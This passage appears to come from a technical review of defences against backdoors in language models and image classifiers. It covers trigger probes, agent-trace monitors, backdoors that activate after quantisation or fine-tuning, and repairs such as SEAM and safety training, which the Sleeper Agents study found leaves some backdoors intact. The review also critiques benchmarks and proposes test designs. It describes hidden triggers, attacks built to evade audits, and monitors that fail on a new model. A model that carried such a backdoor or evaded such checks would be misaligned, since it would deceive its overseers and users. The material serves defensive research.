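It is surprising that such a crude probe worked. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 0.953. Nobody could have picked that direction without triggered examples, but its score shows how far apart the activations for triggering prompts and other coding prompts were through these models' middle layers. The gap was large enough for many directions to pick it up. Anthropic warned that this gap could be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. A backdoor inserted in another way might be much harder to see.

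TrojAI's evaluators later tested probes on more backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe experiments on 40 language models trained for the April 2024 round, including some that didn't qualify for the official test. For each backdoor, the evaluators trained a difference-of-means probe after every layer. The dangerous examples were prompts that ended with the trigger and led the model to produce the planted text within 50 tokens. In one version, the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word.

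Taking the best layer for each backdoor, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.935. The result depended almost entirely on where the planted text had appeared during training:

| Position of the planted text in training | Mean best ROC-AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 |

This makes sense, because the probe reads the activations at the last token of the trigger, when the model is preparing to write the next token. If the planted text may come much later, that next token is probably an ordinary one, and the activations contain less evidence of what will follow. The attack success rate (ASR) mattered much less once the evaluators had separated backdoors whose text comes immediately from those whose text may come later. In the latter group, backdoors with a higher ASR were, if anything, slightly harder to detect.

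In almost every case, the probes were close to their best by the fourth layer, so an operator could in principle stop a request before most of the computation is done.

But the evaluators trained these probes on labelled prompts containing the real trigger, which a real defender doesn't have. A defender who did have them could block a fixed phrase with an ordinary text search. The scores therefore show how well a linear probe can work with ideal information, and they are slightly inflated because the evaluators used the test results to choose the best layer. A probe in a live service would also have to check many positions in each prompt, because the trigger could be anywhere, and each extra position adds a chance of a false alarm. Anthropic's generic question method doesn't need triggered examples, but the TrojAI evaluators didn't try it on their models.

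Labelled examples can also make a probe look better than it is. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that linear probes identified triggered inputs to three agent models with more than 96% accuracy, on test sets where half of the inputs contained a trigger. But the researchers could also predict the labels better than chance from the part of each agent's work before the trigger appeared. The triggered and clean tasks must have differed in some other way, so the 96% can't all be due to the trigger. Every probe study should include this check.

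### Monitoring agents across different models

An agent's trace is a log of the tools it used, the data it handled and the time each step took. A monitor can look for suspicious patterns in this log without access to the model's weights. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether a monitor trained on one model's traces also works on another's.

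The dataset has 1,198 traces, about 200 from each of six models. The models come from five companies and include OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Sanna described each trace by 51 features, such as the average length of a step, the number of files read and the ratio of input to output. A random forest trained on one model's traces correctly classified 92.7% of new traces from the same model, but only 49.2% of traces from the other five. That is no better than guessing, since half of the traces were clean.

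None of the six models was poisoned. To simulate poisoned training data, Sanna put three to five examples of data theft into the agent's instructions, to be followed when a request contained words such as "confidential". To simulate compromised tools, Sanna replaced the agent's normal tools with versions that also copied the data elsewhere. The study therefore provides good evidence about agents with tampered instructions or tools, but little about backdoors in the weights.

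Sanna also made detection easier by keeping a backdoored trace only if at least two features differed from the clean average by more than one standard deviation. A careful attacker would try to keep the theft within the normal range, so 92.7% is probably too optimistic even for a single model.

Sanna blames the failure on timing. Five of the ten timing features varied enormously between models, while none of the 15 features describing the order of the agent's actions did. This explanation is plausible, and the timing differences may come from the servers rather than the models, since each model ran on its own provider's servers. A monitor could therefore flag a model because its server was busy. However, the two least stable features were the number of sensitive words and the variation in output size, which aren't related to timing. Some of the "stable" features didn't vary between models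 at all, so they may have carried no information. Retraining the detectors without the timing features would test the explanation more directly, but Sanna doesn't report doing this.

A detector trained on all six models and told which one it was watching reached 90.6%. A detector trained on the same traces without being told reached 89.8%, a difference of two traces in a test set of about 240. Nearly all of the improvement came from including every model in the training data. Sanna didn't leave one model out of the combined training set, so we don't know whether either detector would work on a seventh. An operator who switches to a new model should assume that the old monitor no longer works until tests show otherwise.

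### Changes between the check and deployment

Operators often run a slightly different model from the one an auditor checked. They may quantise it, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. They may also prune it by removing weights or whole layers, merge it with another model, or fine-tune it on their own data. Each of these changes the weights, and a clean result for the old weights may not apply to the new ones.

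Quantisation shows why. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

When rounded to the nearest 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different models therefore turn into the same quantised model. They can behave differently before rounding, so an auditor who tests one at full precision hasn't tested the quantised model that the operator will run.

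Attackers can exploit this. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built models that behave normally as released but become harmful after any of several common changes. The table gives the share of harmful behaviour for Llama-3.1-8B. The model was meant to start answering harmful requests in the first experiment, mentioning McDonald's in the second, and answering in Chinese when given a trigger in the third.

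| Change made by the user | Answers harmful requests | Mentions McDonald's | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| 4-bit quantisation (NF4) | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| 4-bit quantisation (GGUF) | 11% | 92% | 78% |
| Removing the smallest 20% of weights | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Removing three layers (LaCo) | 80% | 5% | 8% |
| Merging with a safe model (task arithmetic) | 98% | 100% | 94% |

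The harmful behaviour never appeared more than 6% of the time before the models were changed. Afterwards, it appeared more than 20% of the time in 137 of 156 cases, which covered four models and 13 kinds of change. In the third experiment, even an auditor who knew the exact trigger and tried it on the released model would have seen nothing wrong.

Some quantisation methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and the user's choice of sample can also change how the model behaves. With one such method, the model mentioned McDonald's in 16% of answers when Zhan and colleagues used their default sample, and in at least 82% when they used any of three others. Testing therefore needs to cover the quantised version that the operator will run.

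The effect also varies between models. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) tested translation models that could confuse friendly and hostile forces in military messages. The models reversed none of these terms at full precision, but between 56% and 85% of them after quantisation. The researchers also prepared the models for one 8-bit format and then used others. One model's error rate fell from 84% to 46% in one 4-bit format and to 5% in two others, while the second model's fell from 86% to between 5% and 6% in all the 4-bit formats tested. An operator who picks an unusual format might escape an attack by luck, but this is not a reliable defence. The test messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the errors easier to plant.

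Dardini and colleagues point out that comparing the outputs before and after quantisation can expose such a change. The comparison takes little effort, and the operator doesn't need to know how an attacker made the change. But it has to include text on the affected subject, because a test of general translation quality wouldn't have revealed which side the translations described as hostile.

Quantisation can also make detection fail. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) ran five defences on two backdoored image classifiers. At full precision, only Neural Cleanse, the search for small patches, detected the backdoors, and it found both. After 8-bit quantisation it found neither, even though both triggers still worked more than 99% of the time.

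The paper misleadingly describes this as a fall in the detection rate from 20% to 0% across all five defences. According to its protocol, every defence received only clean images. STRIP looks for triggered inputs, and two of the other defences look for poisoned training examples, so these three had nothing to find at any precision.

Neural Cleanse probably failed because the quantised model gave its search no useful gradient to follow. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the patch for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. After quantisation, the search returned exactly 27.9 for every class, and ten classes are very unlikely to need patches of the same size. In a simulated 4-bit version, which kept the calculations in ordinary arithmetic, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier, but not in the CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy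 had fallen to 53%.

Pandey and Ye recommend scanning the model before quantisation. That is sensible for a trigger search, but it would miss behaviour that appears only after quantisation, as in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. An operator should search for triggers in the full-precision model and then test how the quantised one behaves.

Fine-tuning is harder to predict, because it can weaken a backdoor, leave it intact or activate it. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning weakened planted replies. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and it made the model reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news stories, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the stories correctly,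 compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so its accuracy would have given its owner no reason to suspect one.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studied a backdoor that lets an attacker extract the data a company used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for up to ten passes through that data did not weaken the backdoor. The attacker recovered more with each pass, probably because the model had memorised more of the data. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes the worst case for an auditor, in which a model passes safety evaluations and becomes harmful only when the user fine-tunes it on harmless data. In a preliminary experiment, Zhan and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also activate the hidden behaviour in their attack. An operator can't tell in advance which of these effects fine-tuning will have, which is one more reason to repeat any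 check afterwards.

There is much less evidence about changes that don't alter a model's weights. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that an attacker can introduce a backdoor through the system prompt without touching the training data, and Sanna's simulated attacks worked through instructions and tools. Neither study measured how often a harmless new prompt or tool invalidates an earlier clean test result. But if a backdoor's trigger is "Current year: 2024", a system prompt that states the date in that form would set it off on every request. Similarly, if a model that passed its tests as a plain chatbot is later allowed to browse the web, anyone who can edit a page it reads could put a trigger there.

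These experiments show what a deliberate attacker can do, but they aren't evidence that ordinary models turn malicious when compressed. Even so, an audit report should identify the exact file, quantisation format, system prompt and tools that the auditors tested, and the operator should repeat the behavioural tests when any of them changes.

### What a customer can do with outputs only

A customer who uses a model through someone else's service can't scan the weights or run a probe, and may not know when the provider has changed the model. If the service returns token probabilities, the customer can run ConfGuard, which could catch a backdoor the provider doesn't know about. ConfGuard is much less convincing against a malicious provider, a case Wang and colleagues also have in mind, because the provider could alter the probabilities it returns.

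A customer who sees only the model's text can adapt the idea behind STRIP by rewording an important request several times and checking whether the answers still agree. Rewording may remove a rare trigger word, and the answer should then change. This wouldn't help if the trigger is the subject of the request, since every version would contain it. In that case, asking a model from another provider would be a better check, though the two models may disagree for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and someone has to decide which is right.

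The customer can also ask the model a fixed set of questions every week and compare the answers with saved ones. This may reveal that the provider has quantised or retrained the model, but it won't find a secret trigger. For a translation service, the set should include the terms where a mistake would be most serious, such as "friend" and "foe".

Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor shows that no number of clean answers can prove that a model has no backdoor. When a model acts as an agent, restricting what it can do is often easier than recognising the trigger. A rule that stops an agent from sending files to an unknown address works regardless of which model is running, how long each step takes, or whether the cause is a backdoor, a tampered tool or an ordinary mistake. The rule doesn't protect against harm in the text itself, such as a mistranslated warning or a subtle flaw in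 a program, so in those cases the customer has to check the answer.

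## Removing a backdoor and checking that it has gone

Limiting what a model can do leaves the backdoor in its weights. To remove the backdoor, the owner can discard the model or try to repair it. Some repairs require the trigger, but the owner can apply "blind" repairs without knowing the trigger or even whether the model has a backdoor.

| Repair | What the owner does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
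| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on clean examples | Clean training changes the weights that the backdoor depends on |
| Pruning | Removes neurons or weights that seem to matter little for ordinary inputs | The backdoor sits in parts that the model's normal work doesn't need |
| Unlearning | Adds a recovered trigger to ordinary inputs and trains the model to respond normally | The recovered trigger works like the planted one |
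| Distillation | Trains the model to imitate a cleaner "teacher" model | The teacher has no backdoor, or a weaker one |
| Retraining from a trusted point | Returns to an earlier version, or to random weights, and trains again | Both the starting point and the new data are clean |

Retraining is the most convincing repair, but owners often can't do it. If the backdoor is in an adapter and the owner trusts the original model, deleting the adapter is enough. If the poison was in the pretraining text, there may be no clean earlier version, and retraining on the same text would plant the backdoor again. Clean data may also be scarce. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier from scratch on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 92% on the full dataset.

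Fine-tuning takes much less data and computing power. Its weakness is that a backdoored model already gives the right answers on clean examples, so there are few errors to correct and training on them barely changes the weights. Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, is meant to address this by removing the less useful neurons before fine-tuning the rest.

Distillation has a similar weakness. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the owner fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model to make a teacher, then trains the original to match the teacher's internal activity on clean inputs. If fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor from the teacher, the original may keep it too.

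Unlearning targets the backdoor directly, but it can't work better than the search for the trigger. Zhu and colleagues tried unlearning with Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patches. This worked well on traffic-sign classifiers, but much worse on handwritten digits when the trigger was a reflection that could cover the whole picture. After unlearning, two of the four classifiers still gave the attacker's answer on triggered images more often than they gave the right answer on clean ones.

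### Making a model forget

Zhu and colleagues' own method, SEAM (short for selective amnesia), deliberately ruins the model and then restores its normal abilities. It has four steps:

1. Set aside two small sets of clean examples that don't overlap.
2. Give every example in the first set a random wrong label and train the model on them. Draw new wrong labels for each pass.
3. Stop when accuracy on that set falls below 2/*C*, where *C* is the number of classes, or below 60% if that is lower. With ten classes, the limit is 20%.
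4. Train the model on the second set, with correct labels, until it recovers 97% of its original accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues explain the second step with an approximation that treats a network as roughly linear when its weights change only slightly. If the owner trains on inputs *X* with labels *y*, the model's output on any other input *x* changes by about

*K*(*x*, *X*) [*K*(*X*, *X*) + λ*I*]⁻¹ (*y* − *f*(*X*))

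Here *f*(*X*) is the model's current output, *K* measures how similarly the network processes two inputs, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The last factor is the gap between the labels and the model's output. Suppose the model gives a picture of a cat a score of 0.99 for "cat". With the correct label, the gap is only 0.01, so the output hardly changes on any input, including one with the trigger. If the owner labels the picture "ship", the gap is close to 1.

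Zhu and colleagues use this to prove that wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible with a given set of clean images. The proof doesn't guarantee enough forgetting to remove the backdoor. If the network processes triggered images very differently from clean ones, *K*(*x*, *X*) is small, and even a large gap may not disturb the backdoor much.

In a test on CIFAR-10, researchers started with a backdoored classifier that had 92% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%. They trained it for one pass on 1,000 clean images, some or all of which they had deliberately mislabeled. As they raised the number of wrong labels from 100 to 1,000, both accuracy and ASR fell almost to zero, with ASR falling slightly faster.

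The fourth step can restore the normal task quickly because most of the damage is in the layers near the output. The earlier layers, which pick out general features of a picture, change much less. As long as the network represents triggered images differently from clean ones, relearning the clean images does little to restore the response to the trigger, so the backdoor shouldn't return with the normal task.

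The table compares SEAM with other repairs on a CIFAR-10 classifier that the attacker had merged with a small network for recognising the trigger. Each score is (accuracy after − ASR after) / accuracy before. Zhu and colleagues call this fidelity, but TrojAI uses that name for a different formula.

| Clean data available, as a share of the training set | SEAM | NAD | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
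| 10% | 96% | 81% | 44% |
| 1% | 89% | 56% | – |
| 0.1% | 85% | 19% | – |

SEAM scored about 90% on models from five TrojAI rounds, using three to five clean examples per class in the image rounds, and took less than a minute per model. Fine-pruning scored between 63% and 73% and took more than half an hour. SEAM lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 models by only about one percentage point.

SEAM was less successful when the backdoor resembled the normal task. Against an attack that makes triggered and clean images look alike inside the network, it left an ASR of about 22%. Natural trojans, which are triggers that work on clean models, were even harder to remove. The ones Zhu and colleagues found worked on 72% to 85% of images before SEAM and on 43% to 60% afterwards. The remaining rate fell to between 29% and 34% when the recovery images came from outside the original training set. This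 is probably because the model had learned the natural trigger from its training images, so reusing some of them partly restored it.

The method also depends on the kind of model. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes having to rewrite SEAM for software that sorts network traffic into normal and botnet traffic. With only two classes, a wrong label is always the opposite label, so training on wrong labels may teach the model to reverse its answers rather than forget them. The researchers could test SEAM only on a neural network, because there is no clear way to fine-tune other common classifiers, such as random forests.

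A chat model would probably be harder to repair this way than a classifier, because it learned its abilities from an enormous amount of text and a small clean dataset may not restore them. For a classifier, a few labelled examples can restore the last layers.

### Safety training as a repair

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether the safety training that developers already give chat models also removes backdoors. The study introduced the backdoors later used to test Microsoft's scanner and Anthropic's probe. In models with the insecure-code backdoor, the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code they wrote up to fivefold. Without the trigger, these models behaved much like clean ones.

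The researchers tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently to them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors.

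In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. Prompts that nearly matched it became less likely to cause the bad behaviour, but the trigger itself still worked. This is worse for an auditor than a repair that does nothing, because trying prompts that happen to resemble the trigger is one of the few ways to find a backdoor by chance. The study shows that a model can keep a backdoor through all the usual safety training, but not how common such backdoors are, since the researchers planted them.

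Later work found more varied results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents with backdoors not designed to survive further training. After more fine-tuning, some backdoors disappeared, some survived in part and some persisted. Others were "rerouted", meaning that the trigger now led to a different harmful action. In that case, a test for the original action could wrongly suggest that the repair had worked.

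*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes that the way an attacker trains a backdoor can affect whether it survives harmless training later. In one experiment it discusses, poisoned pretraining text that described the unwanted behaviour usually left a higher ASR after further training than text that demonstrated it. In AuditBench, investigators found hidden behaviours more easily in models trained on descriptions, so the backdoors that are hardest to train away may not be the hardest to detect. However, the two studies used different models and attacks, and nobody has tested both persistence and ease of detection on the same backdoors.

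Safety training therefore removes some backdoors but not others. The owner has to measure the result for each model, which isn't possible without knowing the trigger.

### Defences for a chat model

Whether a backdoor can be removed depends as much on its target behaviour as on the repair method. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted five kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat for *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark later published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The trigger made the model refuse ordinary requests in one task and answer harmful ones in the other. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for the five backdoors.

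| Defence | Refuses ordinary requests | Answers harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 38% | 84% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Changing how the model picks each token | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its internal activity consistent. CleanGen checks each reply against a trusted model but leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the backdoor returns if the operator switches CleanGen off.

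The paper's defence table gives the starting attack success rate for harmful requests as 96%, but the paper's own results for that task average 84%. The five figures behind the 96% are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for a different task, misjudging the sentiment of a text, so they look like a copying error. Every defence seems to help a little when compared with 96%, but only CleanGen makes a clear difference when compared with 84%.

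CleanGen's 42% also looks better next to the backdoored models' behavior without a trigger, when they answered about 33% of harmful requests. CleanGen removed most of the trigger's extra effect, but it couldn't restore the refusals that the poisoning had weakened in general.

Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training, which would explain why fine-tuning did nothing against the second kind of backdoor. The content of the clean data probably matters too. Ordinary instructions with helpful answers contradict a backdoor that makes the model refuse, but they don't train the model to reject harmful requests. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals might help, although Hubinger and colleagues' results are a reason for caution.

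Even for unwanted refusals, the averages combine very different results. Fine-tuning reduced one backdoor's ASR from 99% to 11%, but reduced another's only from 95% to 70%. Pruning also made the model's text noticeably worse, raising its perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9. All these results come from one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters.

### How results change with the data and the network

Researchers can test many more combinations on image classifiers because these take less computing power. In their November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues ran published defences against five attacks on three image datasets and four architectures. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. They give the number of defences as 16 in the abstract and 15 in the main text. Of the more than 3,000 experiments, 2,798 finished successfully, which alone took over 170 days of computing time.

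The table shows results for five of the defences, averaged over attacks and architectures. CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet-1K has more than a million larger ones in 1,000 classes. I-BAU approximates the trigger and makes the model unlearn it. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network during training and then replaces that part. Metasift picks out a clean subset of the data before training.

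| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR at 0.5% poison | CIFAR-100: ASR at 5% | CIFAR-100: accuracy at 5% | ImageNet-1K: ASR at 5% | ImageNet-1K: accuracy at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 32% | 21% | 62% | 50% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 25% | 26% | 39% | 4% | 2% |
| Trap and Replace | 27% | 18% | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| Metasift | 8% | 48% | 12% | 0.5% | 71% |
| Spectral signatures | 41% | 80% | 55% | 98% | 16% |

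The best defence on one dataset could be among the worst on another. NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100 but reduced the ImageNet models to 0.1% accuracy, which is what guessing gives with 1,000 classes. Its ASR on ImageNet was 50% even with no attack, so a backdoor can't explain that figure. The repaired models may have been giving the same answer to every picture, which counts as a successful attack whenever that answer is the target.

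Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, and it did so with every architecture. But it left CIFAR-100 models with an accuracy of about 12%, even when the data was clean. An owner who chose a defence from CIFAR-100 results would therefore have rejected the best one for ImageNet.

Changing only the network architecture could also make a defence fail. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the attack success rate to about 7% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% for a vision transformer.

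The effect of the poisoning rate is less clear. Spectral signatures and Metasift left a higher ASR on CIFAR-100 when there was more poison, while both NAD and Trap and Replace left a lower one. This may be because the averages don't cover the same attacks at every rate. One of the five attacks, Narcissus, poisons only pictures from the target class, which makes up just 1% of CIFAR-100. The averages for 5% and 20% therefore probably leave out Narcissus, which was one of the hardest attacks to remove.

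Other attacks looked easy to remove only because they had never worked. Two of the five had an attack success rate below 2% on ImageNet without any defence. Abad and colleagues rightly left some of these cases out of their results, because a repair shouldn't get credit for removing a backdoor that isn't there.

They also repeated one test ten times, with a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied a lot between runs for more than half of them. One successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the method will work again, even on the same network with the same attack.

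Abad and colleagues tested each defence with its default settings, which they accept probably made several look worse than they are. The test is still realistic, because an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't use the attack success rate to tune the settings.

### What a fidelity score hides

A single score makes repairs easier to rank, but it can hide whether a repair left some of the backdoor in place or badly damaged the model. TrojAI's fidelity metric multiplies the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that a repair removes by the share of accuracy that the model keeps. For language models, it replaces accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

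Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on the ToxScreen models. They reasoned that general knowledge is spread throughout a model, while a backdoor from a short round of fine-tuning might occupy only a small part of it. If so, pruning should damage the backdoor first. The table applies the formula to their results for models trained to answer harmful requests. In each case, they removed half of the relevant parts. MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, between the attention layers.

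| What the researchers removed | ASR before | ASR after | Share of MMLU score kept | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 21% | 10% | 75% | 0.39 |
| MLP layers | 21% | 7% | 75% | 0.50 |
| The smallest weights across the whole model | 21% | 2% | 52% | 0.47 |

The last two scores are nearly the same, but the remaining risks differ substantially. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who tries the trigger 20 times has a 77% chance of getting at least one harmful answer when the attack success rate is 7%, and a 33% chance when it is 2%.

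The model with the lower ASR does little better than guessing on MMLU. It scores about 0.30, and guessing gives about 0.25. By the formula, it keeps 52% of the original score of 0.58, but it keeps only about 15% of the original advantage over guessing. The model without half of its MLP layers scores about 0.44 and keeps nearly 60% of that advantage. A model that has lost most of its abilities may also have a low ASR because it can no longer write a harmful answer.

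The starting ASR of 21% is an average over many models, including some in which the backdoor had never worked properly. An average of 7% after pruning could mean that every model still has a weak backdoor, or that a few still have a strong one.

Pruning failed to remove the backdoors that make a model write in a very negative tone. Removing half of the attention heads or MLP layers cut the ASR from 46% to about 26%, but MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44, so pruning damaged the model's knowledge almost as much as the backdoor. When the researchers removed 90%, the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to 0.24, no better than guessing. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor sometimes grows stronger as the model degrades. They may be right, but a separate language model classified the tone of the replies and may have labelled broken text as negative. Testing clean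 models after the same pruning would help settle the question.

Averaging fidelity over clean and poisoned models further obscures how well a repair works. TrojAI treats the ASR part of the formula as 1 for a clean model, so a repair that changes nothing gets a perfect score on every clean model and 0 on every poisoned one. Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard for repaired language models, and its separate MMLU averages for clean and poisoned models imply that three in seven were clean. Doing nothing would therefore have scored about 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, and the poisoned models still had an average ASR of 66% after its repairs.

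The best image result was much better, with a method from SRI's team scoring 0.97 on traffic-sign classifiers. Simple pruning scored 0.52 and also reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. But SRI's method corrects the network's internal activity when an input looks suspicious, and the team trained it on 288 similar networks, half of them poisoned. The owner of a large language model would rarely have such a collection.

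### When the known trigger stops working

If a repair brings the ASR on the known trigger to zero and the model is still useful, the owner first has to consider how many tests produced that result. If the trigger fails in all 200 attempts, the true ASR could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeating a test with the same trigger string doesn't show whether variants of it still work. In ToxScreen, a backdoor planted with phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Those names may still work after the model is trained to unlearn "Joe Biden", because adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes made a model respond to its trigger more precisely instead of removing the response. The test should therefore include related names, paraphrases, different positions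 in the prompt, and any other working strings the search found.

The model may also have a second backdoor. One of the attacks in *BackdoorLLM* puts several trigger words into the same model, and some of TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers had more than one patch. An owner who makes the model unlearn one recovered trigger has no reason to expect that an unrelated one has gone too. A blind repair is more likely to affect both, but the owner can measure its effect only on the trigger they know.

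A backdoor can also come back after it has been removed. Zhu and colleagues say that SEAM disables a backdoor without erasing every trace of it, because it leaves the network's early layers mostly intact. The recovery data therefore has to be very clean. In one test with a recovery set of 5,000 images, one image with the trigger lowered their fidelity score from 98% to 95%, and 50 lowered it to 65%. Even after a successful repair, an attacker could revive the backdoor by poisoning more than 4% of the data in a later round of fine-tuning.

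That last figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because enough triggered examples can plant a backdoor even in a model that never had one. The owner would also need to know how many examples it takes to teach a matched clean control the same response. If the repaired model learns it from far fewer, the repair has probably left part of the backdoor in place. If both models need about the same number, that is better evidence of removal than a low ASR, but only for the trigger the owner tested.

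## Designing a test that shows real coverage

Most published defences have been shown to work on only a narrow range of models and attacks. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences in the 183 papers they reviewed were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Elsewhere they say that 73% were tested only on those two small datasets, which would be a much more serious criticism. It is unclear which version is right.

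| Part of the test | Usual practice in the audited papers |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Three, and rarely more than six |
| Kinds of network | One to three, most often including a ResNet |
| Attacks | One to five, and the newest of the five most popular dates from 2021 |
| Attacker who knows the defence | About 58% of defences face one |
| How well the attack hides | 9 of 183 papers report a measurement |
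| Effect of the defence on a clean model | Most papers don't discuss it |
| Running time | About 5% of papers report it |

Abad and colleagues count 58% of defences as tested against an adaptive attacker, which contradicts their statement that defences "almost never" face one. About four defences in ten still lack such a test, and the count does not distinguish half-hearted attempts to evade a defence from determined ones.

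Abad and colleagues recommend testing on a variety of datasets and attacks, since adding more of the same kind wouldn't help much. A test with ten small-patch triggers, for example, doesn't show whether a defence works against a trigger that changes the style of the whole picture. They also recommend including both easy and hard attacks. In their experiments, one defence, compatibility clustering, left a simple patch attack working on 93.8% of triggered CIFAR-100 images.

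### The steps of a broader test

1. State what the defence can do, for which models and attacks, and what access the defender needs.
2. Build backdoored models that would pass ordinary checks, matched clean controls, and clean models with natural trojans.
3. Keep whole architectures, trigger types, target behaviours and training methods away from the defence's developers.
4. Freeze the settings and the threshold.
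5. Have somebody else run the defence on hidden models.
6. Let attackers who know the defence try to get past it.
7. Repeat the test on the versions that operators will run.
8. Report the result for every combination of conditions, the worst result and the cost.

A claim such as "detects backdoors in language models" is too vague to test, because the developers can dismiss any miss as an unusual case. A testable claim might be that a scanner given the weights but not the training data flags at least 90% of chat models backdoored to answer harmful requests, and fewer than 1% of clean ones. The developers should also specify whether finding any working trigger counts as a success, or only finding the planted one.

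### Building the models

A test should include only backdoors that work. Hughes and colleagues tried four target behaviours in six chat models, and in 6 of the 24 combinations even the strongest backdoor succeeded less than half the time.

However, a strict entry requirement makes the test too easy. TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024 accepted a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues list 28,235 leftover models across ten of the programme's rounds, more than the 19,264 in the official datasets. Some were surplus, but others had missed the requirements. Weak backdoors can still be useful to an attacker, so the test should report results for them separately.

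The backdoored models also have to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Before running the defence, the testers should compare each backdoored model with its matched clean control on standard ability tests, and check how often the backdoored model answers harmful requests without the trigger. If a model fails these checks, a buyer could reject it without a backdoor detector.

The controls stop a detector from succeeding by measuring something other than poisoning, such as the amount of training. TrojAI's testers dealt with a related problem by adding decoys to some training images. The decoys were trigger-like shapes in the wrong colour, in the wrong place or on the wrong kind of sign. The testers kept the labels on these images correct, so the network had to learn the exact rule instead of reacting to any coloured shape.

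Clean chat models could also contain decoys, such as a harmless phrase that makes the model answer in Spanish. Natural trojans, which arise in training without anyone planting them, are harder to score. Flagging one is correct if the detector is claimed to find unsafe models but a false alarm if it is claimed to find sabotage, so the testers have to choose which claim to test before they see the results.

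### Holding back whole conditions

Many tests split a collection of models at random, so the same architectures and triggers appear in both halves. These tests show whether a detector works on more models like those it was trained on. To find out whether it works on an unfamiliar architecture, testers have to keep every model with that architecture out of the training half, as Yang and colleagues did for ArcGen. They have to do the same for triggers and the other conditions.

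Suppose a test covers five architectures, five trigger types and four target behaviours. This makes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations, or cells. The developers receive models with four of the architectures, four of the trigger types and three of the behaviours, which cover 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 cells. The other 52 are new to them in different ways:

| What is new to the developers | Cells |
|---|---|
| One condition, such as the architecture | 40 |
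| Two conditions | 11 |
| All three conditions | 1 |

A suspect model could easily be unfamiliar in all three ways, but only one cell represents that case. The testers can get more evidence by holding back different conditions in turn and having the developers start again each time. Closely related architectures, such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, should be held back together.

Training methods need the same treatment, because detectors did so badly when Yan and colleagues changed the training intensity. Trigger searches need it too, because their developers choose settings and thresholds by trying them on familiar backdoors, even though the searches don't learn from a collection of models.

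### Frozen thresholds and hidden models

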